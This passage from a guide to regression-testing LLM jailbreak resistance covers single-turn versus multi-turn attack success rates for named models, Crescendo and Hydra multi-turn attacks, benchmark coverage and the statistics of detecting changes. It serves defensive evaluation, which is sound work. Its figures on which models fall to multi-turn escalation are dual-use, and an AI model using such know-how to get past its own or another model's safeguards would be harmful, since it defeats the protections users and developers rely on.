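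Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a coding agent that had a 0.00% attack success rate in a commissioned test. A targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample of attempts. The test bounded the success rate only for its own 72 scenarios, so the two results are consistent.

A team can measure part of this problem by keeping some recent attacks out of the set that developers use for repairs. If the attacks in that set succeed 0% of the time and the withheld ones succeed 8% of the time, the repairs do not generalise well. Once developers start using the withheld attacks for repairs, the team needs to withhold new ones.

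### Cisco's study of 15 closed models

A CI check that uses only single-turn prompts is also limited because a model's single-turn score may not predict how it performs in conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, measured both for 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test contained 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model. The table gives nine of the results.

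| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

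The models ranked very differently in single-turn and multi-turn tests. GPT-5.4's single-turn attack success rate was less than a tenth of Nova 2 Lite's, but its multi-turn rate was three times Nova 2 Lite's. Someone choosing between the two on single-turn results alone would have picked the model that was more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

These differences are too large to be sampling noise. Cisco's calculation treats attacks within a conversation as independent, but they are probably correlated, so the real uncertainty is greater than Cisco calculated. Even if each conversation counted as only one trial, though, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would have a margin of error of about nine points, well below the 22-point rise. The lower multi-turn rates are harder to rank because differences such as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 (11%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (16%) could be due to chance.

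Cisco's comparison cannot isolate the effect of conversation on the rise, because the two tests used different prompts. The single-turn results cover subjects such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder and prompt extraction. Cisco also deliberately included prompts known to have high success rates. GPT-5.4 may have done worse in conversation partly because the multi-turn goals were harder to defend against, and its attackers could also adapt.

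A harder multi-turn test cannot fully explain the results, since it would have raised the Nova models' rates too. Either the models respond differently to conversation or they are weak on different subjects. In both cases, the single-turn set was a poor guide to the multi-turn results for someone choosing a model.

Cisco argues that security must move outside the model, to measures such as monitoring and runtime filters. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion and says the findings inform its product Cisco AI Defense. The study tested models without these safeguards or the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, so its rates do not show how often attacks would succeed against such a product. The report also relies on existing success labels without rechecking them. Still, the large falls for the Nova models make the results more mixed than a simple sales argument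 would need.

The Grok results show that a single-turn check can be useful even when its score is misleading. Turning reasoning off raised the single-turn ASR by 10 points and the multi-turn ASR by 45. A single-turn comparison with about 310 prompts per version would have detected the change 80% of the time. It would have alerted the team to the new setting's higher risk but greatly understated the increase in multi-turn ASR.

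### Which public indexes remain single-turn

Public benchmarks can have the same limitation as a CI check. Conley and Chang classify HarmBench, TrustLLM and MLCommons' AILuminate as single-turn, although AILuminate has more than 43,000 prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, notes that later studies using such benchmarks vary in whether they test single-turn prompts, multi-turn escalation or repeated samples. Readers therefore can't tell from a benchmark's name which attack format produced a score.

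Scale Labs' adversarial robustness leaderboard focuses on single-turn attacks. Its separate FORTRESS benchmark, which covers national security risks, contains 500 single-turn prompts written by experienced red teamers. It appears to be the basis of FORTRESS-AA, one of five evaluations in a safety index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index also tests common adversarial techniques and that later versions will include more sophisticated ones.

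Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks in its tests of chemical and biological misuse, but its headline measure is still the chance of success within one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance is 1.4% in the chemical test, so the average success rate after 100 independent attempts could be as high as 76%. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead measures the cost of breaking a model, which was under $300 for two of the four models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

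### How large a change a check can detect

A CI check also needs a rule for deciding when a higher score indicates a real regression. Conley and Chang propose two triggers. A team would hold a release for review if attack success rose by more than 3 percentage points in any of the three most effective attack procedures or the three weakest content types. It would also review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differed by more than 15 points.

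The 3-point trigger was chosen because the largest margin of error for any model's single-turn rate was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to a single measurement. The margin for the difference between two independent measurements is about 1.4 times as large, or 2.98 points, so the trigger barely exceeds it even when all 2,006 prompts are used.

Results are noisier for the smaller groups to which the rule applies. Suppose an attack procedure has 100 prompts and succeeds 37.5% of the time on two equally secure versions. If the results are independent, chance alone will produce a rise of more than 3 percentage points about a third of the time. Sending the same prompts to both versions would reduce the noise, but a team should still calculate a separate margin for each group.

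For a model with a low success rate, the same trigger is too lax. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the number of successful attacks but adds only 2 points. To detect it, a tester can estimate the required number of trials per version as

$$n \approx \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The constants correspond to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the change. With rates of 1% and 3%, the answer is about 770 trials per version.

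With that many trials, a rise of about 1.4 points is statistically significant. Cisco's 3-point rule, applied to the same data, would catch the tripling only about 8% of the time. A team that already knows the old rate accurately needs fewer trials, which is why a check of 200 prompts could catch the tripling 72% of the time in the earlier example.

Small improvements take much larger samples to detect. Kaur calculates that a two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per version to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. If no attack succeeds against either version, the scores can't show which is safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem with 2,000 runs per model. It proposes partly reversing the effect of fine-tuning on the model's output probabilities to make failures more common, measuring them, and estimating the original rate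 from the results.

Cisco's trigger, a 15-point gap between a model's single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates, is unlikely to respond to noise alone, but it does not measure regression between versions. It flagged eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It did not flag Claude Opus 4.5, whose multi-turn rate was five times its single-turn rate, because the gap was only 9 points. The trigger is useful for finding models whose single-turn scores are unrepresentative. To find a version that has become less secure, a team should compare its multi-turn rate with that of the previous version.

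### A tiered schedule

A team can run cheap checks often and more demanding ones less often. The sizes below are suggestions for a chatbot or a simple agent. The costs are based on Fable 5.2's prices and the same message lengths as before, and exclude the attacker model, the judge and any reasoning tokens.

| When | Test | Size | What it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Replay stored single-turn prompts | 200 prompts, one reply each | A rise from a known 1% to 3%, 72% of the time | $7 |
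| Every night | Replay a larger single-turn set | 770 prompts, one reply each | A rise from 1% to 3%, 80% of the time | $28 |
| Every night | Run multi-turn attacks with restarts | 100 goals, five attempts each, up to ten turns | A rise from 10% to 25% in the share of goals broken, 80% of the time | Up to $235 |
| Before release | Run new adaptive attacks | Several independent campaigns | Weaknesses that the stored attacks miss | Depends on the threat |

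The nightly single-turn replay gives the daytime checks an accurate baseline and can reveal a silent model update. The multi-turn test detects only large changes because it covers 100 goals, and repeated attempts at the same goals are no substitute for new ones. If the team uses a different 100 each night, a week covers 700, enough to detect a rise in attack success from 10% to 15% between two versions.

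*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, a page in the documentation for the popular testing tool Promptfoo, gives sample limits that a nightly test might use. They allow five turns for Crescendo, with up to five backtracks, and ten turns for Hydra, a branching attack. A five-turn limit saves money but would have missed about 12% of the successes in Ozmen and Majumdar's Crescendo experiments, which allowed eight turns.

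The documentation gives no prices but warns that more turns take longer and cost more. It recommends using multi-turn attacks on fewer tests, choosing a cheaper model provider, or using a simpler iterative attack. Running fewer tests makes changes harder to detect. A cheaper model may also change the result, whether it replaces the attacker or the target.

By default, Promptfoo stops Crescendo after its first success, so testers learn whether the attack can achieve its goal but not how many later turns would also have worked. It also leaves off a feature that answers the target's clarifying questions, so a customer-service agent that keeps asking for an account number could appear secure because the attack never gets past the question. The documentation advises turning the feature on for agents that often ask such questions.

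Agents that use many tools can cost much more to test. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so a test with 100 runs in each of 50 scenarios could cost $25,000 to $75,000. His own experiments cost only about 3 cents per run. For expensive agents, he recommends sequential testing, in which the tester reviews the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. In his experiments, this reduced runs by 78%.

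Wald's sequential test, which Bhardwaj adapts, can distinguish a 1% attack success rate from a 3% one. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the test clears a new version after 77 trials without a success. One success raises the minimum to 132 trials, and three successes in the first 28 are enough to block the version. If the team runs out of money before the test clears or blocks the version, Bhardwaj's framework returns "inconclusive" instead of a pass. Stopping early saves money but gives a weaker bound, because 77 trials without a success are still compatible with a success rate of up to 3.8%.

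Before release, the team needs attacks that adapt to the new version, with a budget based on the attackers it expects. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so a team that wants several trials has to rerun the campaign with different operators or random seeds and share no information between runs.

A failed campaign is informative only if the same method usually breaks weak models and rarely breaks acceptable ones. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable models, one failure would reduce those odds by only a third. Teams should also run the campaign on a model with a known weakness. If it can't break that model, its failure against the new one provides little reassurance.

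When a campaign succeeds, the team can add the attack to the stored set and replay it after every later change. The team should withhold some variants from the developers making the repair, so that the next nightly test can show whether they fixed the weakness or only blocked the original wording.
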